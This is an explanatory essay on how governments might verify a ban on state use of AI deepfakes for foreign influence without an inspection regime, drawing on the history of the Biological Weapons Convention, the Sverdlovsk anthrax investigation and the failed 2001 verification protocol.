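# Verifying bans on state misuse of AI without an inspection regime

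## What a ban on state misuse of AI would forbid, and what verifying it means

A ban on state misuse of AI commits governments not to use artificial intelligence for certain purposes, such as deceiving another country's public. Verifying the ban means gathering evidence on whether a government complies and judging that evidence by an agreed procedure. Arms control treaties often assign this to an inspection regime, a treaty body with the right to visit sites and demand records on a state's territory. Such a regime seems unlikely for AI misuse because inspectors would need access to intelligence services and their secret files, so governments would have to check on one another from outside.

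An invented case shows what verifiers would be checking. Four days before a presidential election, a video spreads online in which the leading challenger appears to promise a donor control of the country's ports. The challenger has never met the donor. An intelligence agency in a neighbouring state made the video with commercial software and gave it to accounts that pose as local reporters. The video is a deepfake, meaning realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The video and the false accounts are part of an influence campaign, a coordinated effort to sway a foreign public while hiding who is behind it. The neighbouring government denies any involvement.

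*Old Propaganda, New Technology* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two real events from the war in Ukraine that come close. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky urging Ukrainian troops to surrender. It also ran briefly on a hacked television station, and Zelensky answered within hours with a video of his own. In November 2023 a more sophisticated fake showed the commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, appearing to announce a coup, and it circulated on Telegram channels aligned with the Kremlin.

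### Having, developing and using

Suppose the two governments in the invented case had signed a treaty to prevent all this. It might have barred them from having the technology, from developing it, or only from using it on each other's voters, and verifiers would have to check for something different in each case.

A ban on possession works best for physical objects that few people need. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states declare their stocks of poison gas and inspectors watch them destroy it. A ban on development applies earlier, to work in laboratories and at test ranges. A ban on use restricts neither possession nor development. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, and several signatories went on making and storing them.

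For deepfakes, only a ban on use is workable, because the tools are already widely available. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), a draft for a working group of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain. Minors used an application they accessed through Telegram to turn girls' social media photographs into fake nude images. A treaty can hardly deny an intelligence agency tools that minors can get through a messaging service. Nguyen similarly argues that deepfakes now take so little money and skill to make that militias and lone agitators can make them too.

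A ban on development runs into the same difficulty and also the problem of dual use, meaning that the same tool serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. Deepfakes are not unlawful in themselves, as Peralta Gutiérrez notes, and they have artistic, satirical and educational uses. The software a film studio uses to dub an actor could also make a deepfake of an election candidate.

Ukraine told the same working group that regulation should cover "targeted state policy" on AI-generated content as well as what individuals do. A treaty on those lines could forbid a government to run a unit that makes fakes of foreign politicians, even if the unit had not yet released any. But from outside, the unit would look like any other office with computers, and only someone with access to its orders could tell what it was for. Without inspectors, the treaty would in practice ban only the use of the fakes.

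Under a ban on use, an outside observer has nothing to look at until a state breaks the ban. But a violation can be easier to detect than under a ban on possession, because a deepfake works only if people see it, whereas a state can hide a stockpile for decades.

### From the act to the response

Verifying a ban on use is a chain of steps, and the invented case can be followed along it.

Somebody must first observe the act. This is nearly automatic when a clip appears on public platforms four days before a vote. It would be harder if the agency had sent an audio message to a few thousand voters in private chat groups.

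Next, somebody must show that the act falls under the ban. Technical forensics, the examination of a file for signs of AI generation, editing or origin, can help establish whether the clip is fake. Even a proven fake might fall outside the ban because it is satire or an advertisement by a domestic rival. A deepfake ban would also miss some deceptions. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) points out that information manipulation can rely on true material. A genuine clip of the challenger with a misleading caption might do as much damage as a fake.

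The next step is attribution, which means identifying who is responsible, with a stated level of confidence. The Zaluzhnyi video shows why this is difficult. A Telegram channel's support for the Kremlin does not establish that a Russian official ordered the video, and international law has its own rules on when a state is responsible for people who are not its officials. Biometric Update's *Deepfake protocols for world leaders needed now* remarks that someone, "probably in the Kremlin", had approved the Zelensky fake. "Probably" is enough for a commentator, but a government that wants its allies to impose sanctions may need more certainty.

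The work described so far is largely monitoring, the evidence-gathering part of verification. Verification also requires getting other states to accept the finding. The target's security service may be certain because of an intercepted call it cannot reveal, while third countries may still see one government accusing another. An agreed procedure for judging evidence is meant to solve this problem, and it is the part most obviously missing when there is no treaty body.

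Last, somebody has to respond to a violation, whether with sanctions, expulsions or public exposure. Findings without consequences give a government little reason to keep its word.

The chance of failure grows with each step. If each of the first four steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about two times in five. Speed also matters. In the invented case, the election is four days away, and a finding accepted a month later could be used to punish the neighbour but could not give the challenger the election back.

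### What binds states now

No treaty expressly forbids a state to make deepfakes or spread them abroad. Several bodies of law cover related conduct, but most do not apply to an intelligence agency trying to influence a foreign public.

The closest treaty in subject is the Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius. It covers public authorities and private actors working for them. Article 5 requires each party to take measures that seek to ensure AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions and processes, and Article 8 calls for transparency requirements that include identifying AI-generated content. Read alone, these provisions might seem to cover the neighbouring agency.

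Article 3 removes most of that. The convention does not cover matters of national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions and processes. An agency that faked a candidate at home would therefore violate that condition, but one that faked a foreign candidate would do so only if it broke some other rule of international law.

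The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. With some exceptions, it requires those who deploy deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. But *Article 2*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body runs them. An EU proposal on the convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, adds that the Act also excludes AI output used in the Union exclusively for national security. A foreign service whose deepfake reached European voters could try to invoke that exclusion. The scope of the exclusion is unclear, and a contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog expects difficulty distinguishing national security from public security. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, its stated aim was to simplify implementation.

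According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the drafters left military systems out because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework. Both European texts therefore rely on general international law, so it matters a good deal what that law forbids.

The main rule of international law here is non-intervention, which bars a state from using coercion to intervene in matters that another state may decide freely. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and gave the choice of a political system as an example of a protected matter. Elections plainly qualify, so the harder question is whether an influence activity is coercive. The Council of Europe experts conclude that influence activities are not prohibited intervention unless they are coercive, and that many common manipulation practices may therefore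 fall outside the rule as states currently understand it.

On the prevailing reading, the neighbour in the invented case has lied to the voters but has not coerced their state. One can argue that it has coerced the state, because a voter who acts on a forged confession has not chosen freely, and if enough voters do so, the foreign agency has in effect made the country's decision. But the same reasoning would also cover much ordinary propaganda, and governments have not settled how the rule applies to digital activity.

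Narrower rules incidentally cover some deepfakes. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must outlaw war propaganda, as well as appeals to racial, national or religious hatred that incite violence or discrimination, and that duty would cover a deepfake calling for a pogrom. Nguyen explains that the law of armed conflict has long allowed deceiving enemy forces, unless the deception amounts to perfidy, such as misusing protected symbols. Some duties fall on the targeted state. In a 2025 judgment on British applicants' complaint about foreign interference, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may have to protect its elections from a hostile power, but found that the United Kingdom had not failed to do so.

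The United Nations also has norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. A group of government experts agreed on eleven in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. They deal mostly with matters such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a state's territory for wrongful acts. In 2021, a successor group noted with concern that states were running covert information campaigns against one another. But the norms are voluntary, none mentions deepfakes, and they do not establish a body to rule on complaints.

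### Proposals for a deepfake agreement

The Council of Europe is the furthest along. In May 2026 its ministers asked the Secretary General for proposals on negotiating an instrument, possibly a framework convention, against "foreign information manipulation and interference". Council officials prefer a framework convention and have said that any criminal provisions would be optional for states. The experts' study emphasises resilience, shared practice and cooperation among the targets of such campaigns. This is a sensible programme for defenders, but it does not commit those running the campaigns to stop, and Russia, which Ukraine and its allies accuse most often, left the organisation in 2022.

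In a parallel effort on deepfakes and criminal law, national delegations agreed less about covering deepfakes that affect politics than about covering sexual ones. Peralta Gutiérrez reports the results of a January 2026 questionnaire, which sixteen of nineteen delegations answered. Twelve wanted a future instrument to address sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Only eight wanted it to address deepfakes that seriously affect democratic processes, public order or security, and one delegation thought this category too broad to fit safely with free expression. Eleven favoured a non-binding recommendation and only three a convention, though delegations could choose more than one form.

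Two proposals from the United States aim at governments more directly. In *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposes a Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement. States would require a standard label on all AI-generated or AI-altered media meant for the public. They would also punish individuals, including officials and contractors, who deliberately spread unlabelled fakes. States that failed to adopt such laws would face sanctions or tariffs. Checking for a label is easier than judging whether the purpose was deceptive, but the rule does little to identify who made the media. An agency that hides behind false accounts will also leave off the label, and Kent relies on "continuous monitoring" without saying who would do it. She cites nuclear agreements as a model, but the main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty,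 relies on inspectors.

A January 2023 report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a more modest proposal. According to Biometric Update, it called for a code of conduct and for American leaders to borrow the "equities process" they already use for cyber weapons, in which officials weigh an operation's expected gain against its risks. The report did not rule out using deepfakes on an adversary. Such a process may well prevent some reckless operations, but it happens inside one government, and a foreign state could not know whether the weighing took place.

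### The commitments of autumn 2026

Governments made promises to one another about AI in late 2026, but hardly any that another state could check. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating with China about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely. Both quoted passages mention exchanging views, but neither commits a government to refrain from anything, so there is no compliance to verify. An incident channel could still be useful in the invented case, for raising the accusation before making it public.

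The November understanding has more content because it sets a rule about how AI is used. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the rule will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Checking it would be harder than checking a deepfake ban, because the people hit by a strike may be unable to tell whether an officer approved it or a machine launched it alone.

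Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the proposed guardrails, which include independent expert checks on whether AI developers manage their risks. The announcement does not mention checks on governments. It refers to keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors" but does not say whether a state could be one. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China on board, which is perhaps a reason for Britain not to raise checks on governments.

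### The nearest precedent

States have once before banned a whole class of dual-use activity without providing for inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Since the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, its first article defines the ban by the purpose of the work, not by a list of forbidden items. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. From 1995 the Ad Hoc Group negotiated a compliance protocol that would have added site visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The parties still rely on weaker substitutes, chiefly confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations about their own biological activities that nobody checks on site.

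## How the talks on verifying the biological weapons ban collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the governments that wrote it wanted Soviet agreement more than they wanted checks. In August 1968 Britain proposed that the disarmament negotiators in Geneva separate biological weapons from chemical ones and deal with them first, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft convention. The Soviet bloc and many neutral and non-aligned states disliked the split. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, they came to accept it partly because President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whether or not a treaty followed. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that this reversed the usual order,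 in which states negotiate first and disarm afterwards. The announcement probably also made a weak treaty easier for Washington to accept, since it had already renounced its weapons without asking for anything in return and gave up little more by signing an unverified ban.

Non-aligned states pressed for strict verification, but the negotiators put the demand off amid Cold War tension, according to the Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). American officials doubted that Moscow would accept any on-site verification, whether for chemical or biological weapons, writes the consultant Glenn Cross (2021). According to a popular account, Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), the Soviet Union announced its support in 1971 on condition that the verification provisions were removed, and the Americans and British agreed because they needed Moscow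 in the treaty. The two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts on 5 August 1971, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the negotiators finished within eight weeks.

In *The BWC Protocol*, Kenneth Ward (2004) calls the Biological Weapons Convention "self-policing". Each government would monitor the others with its own intelligence services. If it found evidence of a violation, it could request consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union, which had a veto on the Council, signed the convention without intending to comply.

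### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

From the mid-1970s Moscow built up Biopreparat, a huge biological weapons research organisation disguised as a civilian one. Outsiders got their first good look at the Soviet programme by accident, when people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax in April 1979. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mostly kills livestock, and both superpowers had worked on it as a weapon. At least 68 people died. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood upwind of them.

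News of the outbreak took six months to get out. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace it to an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, which ran a vague report in October 1979 and a fuller one early the next year that described an explosion and a thousand deaths. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

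Soviet officials said that people had caught anthrax by buying and eating meat from infected animals, and that the Americans were inventing a scandal to speed up the arms race. The cover story was plausible because much of it was true. Anthrax was endemic in the region, animals south of the city had died of it, and vets had reported the animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

The CIA did not believe the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Around 1980 its analysts called the evidence for a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling". But the agency asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, to review the material, and he was not persuaded. Much of it came second hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Washington was also accusing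 Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. Other scientists pointed out that the convention allows defensive research, so even a proven leak from Compound 19 would not prove a violation.

In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States with autopsy data and a detailed tally of 96 anthrax cases, 79 of them gastrointestinal, and 64 deaths. The Soviet state had caused the outbreak, but the physicians blamed tainted meat. Meselson, the best-known independent expert, called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989, ten years after the outbreak, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

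### The defectors and the admission

Insiders changed what the West knew about the Soviet programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the scale of the work. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to show how Moscow responded. The Foreign Ministry cautiously suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk, but backed down when the defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. When the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met the US Secretary of State in August, his talking points included the line "We have no biological weapons."

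The two sides eventually agreed on visits, and in January 1991 British and American experts toured parts of the complex. The visits made them more suspicious, but the Soviet government still admitted nothing. A second senior insider, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, later told American officials that the programme was larger than they had alleged.

The admission came only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so in public.

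### What the epidemiologists found

Yeltsin's statement did not explain how the victims had caught the disease, and some of his own officials disputed it. In June 1992, after years of refusals, Meselson got a team into the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the epidemic from other sources, as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of those people, and nine survivors or their families. They also read the gravestones in the part of the cemetery the city had set aside for anthrax victims, and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

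Then they worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Of the 66 patients they could place, 57 were inside a strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, and one man's diary showed that the course began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew straight down the strip for most of that Monday. Fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month showed wind from that direction. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

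Russian pathologists who had examined the bodies in 1979 published autopsy evidence in 1993 that the victims had inhaled the spores. Tainted meat would have infected the gut instead, and the cases would not have followed the wind direction.

Because people went on dying for nearly two months, CIA analysts had supposed that a cloud killed the first victims and infected meat killed the later ones. The study also corrected this account, with Meselson and colleagues attributing all the deaths to the cloud. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and among the Sverdlovsk dead the longest gap between exposure and illness was 43 days.

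The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that a defensive laboratory might hold, and wrote that nobody yet knew what Compound 19 had been doing. American weapons specialists thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax. William Patrick, a veteran of the US programme, recalled that he and his colleagues "hooted" at the low estimate. Alibek's account supported them. He said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. Some in Moscow never accepted any of this. In 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defence told an interviewer that, according to his computer analysis, the most likely cause was sabotage meant to discredit the institute.

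It took thirteen years to get an admission and fifteen to get published proof of how the people died. American analysts used satellites and intercepts to reach roughly the right answer within about a year, but that evidence could not convince anyone inclined to doubt Washington. Interviews, graves, autopsies and wind records settled the cause of the outbreak for almost everyone outside the Russian military. The evidence of what the compound was for, and therefore of whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, came from Pasechnik, Alibek and Yeltsin.

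The team traced the spores to Compound 19 without entering it, which is encouraging for a ban without inspectors. But they did have to enter the city, and until 1992 Moscow could refuse to let them in. A government investigating a foreign deepfake would be better placed, since the video and the people who saw it are in its own country. It would still have to establish what the people responsible were doing and on whose orders, which the epidemiologists could not do.

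### From Iraq to a negotiating mandate

The Sverdlovsk dispute was still unresolved when the Gulf War of 1991 drew international attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme and made the lack of inspectors a wider concern. Negotiators were then completing a Chemical Weapons Convention with detailed inspection rules. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, explain that some governments saw a chance to create similar rules for biological weapons. They tried that September at the third review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. Ward writes that the United States blocked them because it did not think an international body could verify the ban, and that it would agree only to a technical study.

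The study group became known as VEREX, short for verification experts. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures. Twelve on its first list were off-site measures, such as reading a country's scientific publications, collecting declarations, and watching from satellites and aircraft. The other nine were on-site measures, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples, conducting medical examinations, and installing permanent monitoring instruments. For each measure, the experts asked what information it would yield, whether it could tell forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect commercial secrets. They also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries involved reported that the visits had not compromised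 confidential business information.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) contained findings that both supporters and opponents of inspections could cite. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was cheating, but also that some measures would strengthen the convention and that certain combinations could provide more information than the same measures used separately. They most often wanted to combine declarations with other measures, which makes sense because a declaration gives visitors something to check. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", but supporters of inspections thought they justified calling a special conference.

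By then Washington had moved. The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verifying the ban, but thought that a protocol, meaning a supplementary treaty, could still deter cheating by making biological work more open. In September 1994 the special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group and gave it a mandate with four parts:

- definitions of terms and objective criteria
- stronger confidence-building measures
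- measures to promote compliance
- measures to carry out Article X, the convention's promise of scientific exchange for peaceful purposes

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, reads this list as a record of what each bloc demanded for its consent. The Western states wanted the compliance measures, Russia insisted on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that worked with China, insisted on Article X. The conference could agree on a mandate only by including all these demands. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote the key phrase in the mandate's goal, "possible verification measures", which committed nobody to verification.

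### Six years of brackets

The BWC Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. It worked by consensus, so any delegation could block any decision. From 1997 the delegates negotiated over a "rolling text", a single draft in which they put square brackets around any disputed wording. In one passage, they had bracketed the number of days that states would have to submit declarations, and the word "verification" in "verification protocol". In the following years, most Western governments stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of enhancing confidence in compliance.

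After four years of drafting, the last version of the protocol was 343 pages long, with disputed passages marked by brackets. Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones, an average of more than three disputed passages a page. The disputes concerned matters as basic as who could order an investigation and whether the protocol should define "biological agent".

The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had also chaired VEREX. On 30 March 2001 he proposed a compromise, the "composite text", which removed the brackets by choosing an answer to each open question. He wanted agreement before the convention's next review conference that November.

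### How the 2001 text would have worked

Tóth's draft would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff and an Executive Council of 51 elected states. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes its three layers of machinery.

Each state would first declare any past weapons programme and, every year by 30 April, its biodefence work and its most relevant facilities. The facilities included every laboratory at the highest containment level, and those one level down that exceeded a certain size and did certain kinds of work, such as producing vaccines. A state that failed to declare could lose its vote and its access to other states' declarations.

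Tóth's text also provided for up to 120 visits a year. Between half and three-quarters would go to declared facilities picked at random. States had argued over how to share these out, and Tóth tied a country's chance of being visited to the number of facilities it declared, with a minimum of two visits every five years and a maximum of seven in any one year. The host would have fourteen days' notice and receive at most four visitors, and its own staff would operate the cameras. Some pharmaceutical production plants would be exempt for at least the first few years. Other visits would help states that asked for assistance, or clear up doubts about a declaration. If letters and a meeting did not resolve a doubt, and the state did not offer a visit within 21 days, the Council could vote to impose one.

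The last layer was the challenge investigation, which any member could request if it suspected another of breaking the ban. The Council's voting rule depended on what the requesting state wanted investigated and where.

| Subject of the investigation | When it would go ahead |
|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Only if a simple majority voted for it |
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Unless three-quarters voted to stop it |
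| Alleged use on another member's territory | Unless a simple majority voted to stop it |
| A disease outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Unless two-thirds voted to stop it |
| A disease outbreak on another member's territory | Only if a simple majority voted for it |

A state that asked for an investigation on its own territory would nearly always get one, but it would usually have to win a vote to have another country investigated.

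If the protocol had existed during the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the United States would have needed a majority of the Council to send a team to the city, and a second majority to extend the investigation to Compound 19. Inside the compound, the Soviet hosts could have covered equipment, closed off sensitive rooms they said were unrelated, and refused sampling, though they would have been expected to show their compliance in some other way. A facility team would have had 84 hours, but a field team of up to 30 people could have spent 30 days in the city, where Meselson's group found its proof in 1992. So even this cautious scheme might have exposed the leak, provided that the Council voted for a team and the KGB had not reached the hospital records first.

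Without a protocol, the nearest equivalent was a possible investigation by the UN Secretary-General, and only if the state concerned invited one.

### 25 July 2001

The group's last session opened on 23 July. According to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said over the first two days that Tóth's text should be the basis for agreement. Two more spoke in favour on the morning of the 25th. Then the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", because in its view the protocol would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk.

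Few people in the room were surprised by the American rejection, which newspapers had been predicting for two months. Rissanen (2001), who was following the talks for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported in *United States Rejects Protocol* that delegates were surprised, however, by how blunt it was and by Washington's refusal to keep negotiating any protocol of this kind. Nobody replied at once, but a few hours later Canada expressed regret and Japan disappointment, while Cuba complained that the United States was holding the rest of the world hostage. The negotiations stopped that August.

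### Who or what ended the talks

The simplest explanation for the collapse is that the United States withdrew its support. Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British academics who had spent years supplying the talks with briefing papers, called the decision a huge mistake and argued that it contradicted Washington's record. In 1994 the American delegation had proposed a mandatory, legally binding regime with short-notice on-site measures. In 1998 it joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. It had submitted only 16 of the negotiating group's more than 450 working papers, against 78 from South Africa, and it hinted in hardly any of them that it objected to the whole approach.

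Counting papers is a weak test, because a delegation can also object from the floor, and Mahley said that his had been doing so since 1995. His later account is more damaging. He wrote in 2010, in a passage that Dando and Whitby reproduce, that senior American leaders had never made the protocol a priority. Government agencies found fault with other countries' proposals, but nobody devised better ones. American drug and biotechnology companies also feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets.

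Ward accepts that the American statement ended the negotiations but thinks the 1994 mandate had already doomed them. Russia wanted definitions that would have narrowed the ban, and Western governments suspected that Russia was protecting a programme of its own. When the American delegation pointed out that Russia's proposals left no way to investigate an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk, the Russians answered, even after Yeltsin's admission, that tainted meat had caused it.

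Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a separate campaign against the export controls that Western states used to keep sensitive equipment from countries they distrusted. They wanted an expert panel that could overrule refusals to export. Other non-aligned proposals would have let requests for technical assistance reduce the number of random visits, in some years to zero. Ward also criticizes his own side. The European Union wanted a system close to the one for chemical weapons, parts of the American government wanted a much smaller one, and the disagreement left nobody to lead.

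Ward's best evidence comes from the spring of 2001. Russia and China wanted Tóth to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from his draft. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text, in which brackets marked the disputed wording. Ward argues that the talks were already deadlocked by then because they required consensus.

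The atmosphere may have been better than he remembers. That same session ended "with applause and some sense of accomplishment" (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*), and by July more than 50 states were willing to work from the text he describes as dead on arrival. But states could accept the text as a basis for agreement and still object to its contents. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the ambassador reports what he had heard from other delegations that week. One wanted to delete the references to confidential business information. Another demand was that separate export control arrangements dissolve once the protocol took effect, which Washington would never have agreed to under Bush or Clinton.

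Another reading is that scientific, diplomatic and legal obstacles together caused the collapse, and that many governments added to them. Ward points out that equipment fitting in a single room can make enough agent for a devastating attack, that nearly all of this equipment has peaceful uses, and that a state able to grow large quantities within days needs no stockpile for inspectors to find. Delegations also could not agree whether defining the convention's terms would amount to amending it. Revill and colleagues, two of whom had been diplomats at the talks, write that other major powers shared the American worries to some extent. Dando and Whitby note that some states that had seemed to be dragging their feet during the talks later became, surprisingly, keen advocates of verification.

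This wider explanation fits the record best, but the United States still made the final decision. Ward's claim that the talks would have failed anyway is plausible but untestable, because the American refusal came before the last round of bargaining, when holdout governments often settle. He concedes that the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks went through a similar stage and still produced treaties.

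The Ad Hoc Group has never formally ended. When the convention's members set up a new working group to look at compliance again, they specified that it did not replace the 1994 mandate, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats this.

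## The view that a ban nobody can verify should not be made

Some critics of arms control hold that a government should not sign a ban if it cannot tell whether the other signatories are keeping it. The fullest official version of their reasoning is the speech in which Ambassador Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. But Mahley objected to the proposed checks, not to the ban itself. At a press conference shortly afterwards, he said that the convention's prohibitions remained a "solemn obligation" for all 143 members. He also repeated Washington's long-standing view that the convention was not verifiable "by what we mean by that word" (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The American position was therefore that an unverifiable ban could be worth keeping. To justify rejecting such a ban, the critics also have to show that a promise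 nobody can check does harm.

### Mahley's objections to the protocol

Mahley thought the negotiators were wrong to take the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, he said, so a limited number of plants make them, using equipment that inspectors can recognise. States can list those plants, and any plant missing from the list is automatically suspicious. Nobody can draw up such a list for biology, because almost any site that does biological work on some scale could make weapons. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and said they changed too often for any declaration to stay complete.

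Mahley called the mixture of partial declarations and occasional visits in Tóth's draft "twice-removed randomness". He added that most visits would take place in the states least likely to cheat, because most of the world's biological work is done there.

Pearson and colleagues answered that the declarations were not random and would cover the sites that mattered most. National surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Assuming 2,500 declared facilities worldwide, Pearson and colleagues put the chance of a random visit to any one of them at about 3.6 per cent a year. Over ten years that comes to roughly three in ten. A government might take that risk seriously, but could avoid it entirely by doing the forbidden work at an undeclared site.

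Some supporters of inspections accepted Mahley's numbers. John Holum, President Clinton's arms control director, spoke of "literally thousands of sites" in remarks in Bonn published by the Acronym Institute, but he still wanted compulsory declarations, visits and challenge inspections. They disagreed with Mahley about whether an incomplete list is worth having.

Mahley's next objection concerned secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose. If the rules let states leave some biodefence sites off their declarations, a cheat could hide banned work there. If the rules covered every site, the risk to legitimate secrets became "truly unbearable". Companies had a similar worry. A visitor who saw a plant's total capacity could work out the size of its market, and the layout of the production line might show a competitor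 how the company kept costs down.

His critics had good evidence on this point. Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, to sites including vaccine plants, drug companies and two biodefence facilities, and conclude that the risk to secrets was minimal. In September 2000 Mahley had told a congressional subcommittee that chemical weapons inspectors had visited American military and commercial sites without compromising any secrets, and that he was confident secrets could be protected equally well in biology. The practice visits are weaker evidence than they look, because cooperative hosts had invited the visitors. They show that a host can protect its secrets from polite visitors, but a determined spy on the visiting team would be harder to guard against.

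Mahley also thought that visits would mislead people. At a guilty site, he said, they had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful". The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in 1999, gives two reasons for this. Medical research and weapons research differ mainly in "state of mind and intent", and a cheat would declare the incriminating rooms confidential, leaving the visitors with nothing to report. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the convention's members in November 2001 that the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor" and everyone else "a false sense of security".

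An honest company, though, could look guilty if it denied inspectors the same access. Mahley feared that hostile governments or business rivals would make unfounded accusations, and that a firm could refute them only at a cost and after the commercial damage was done. Pearson and colleagues replied that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had predicted the same thing and that it had not happened.

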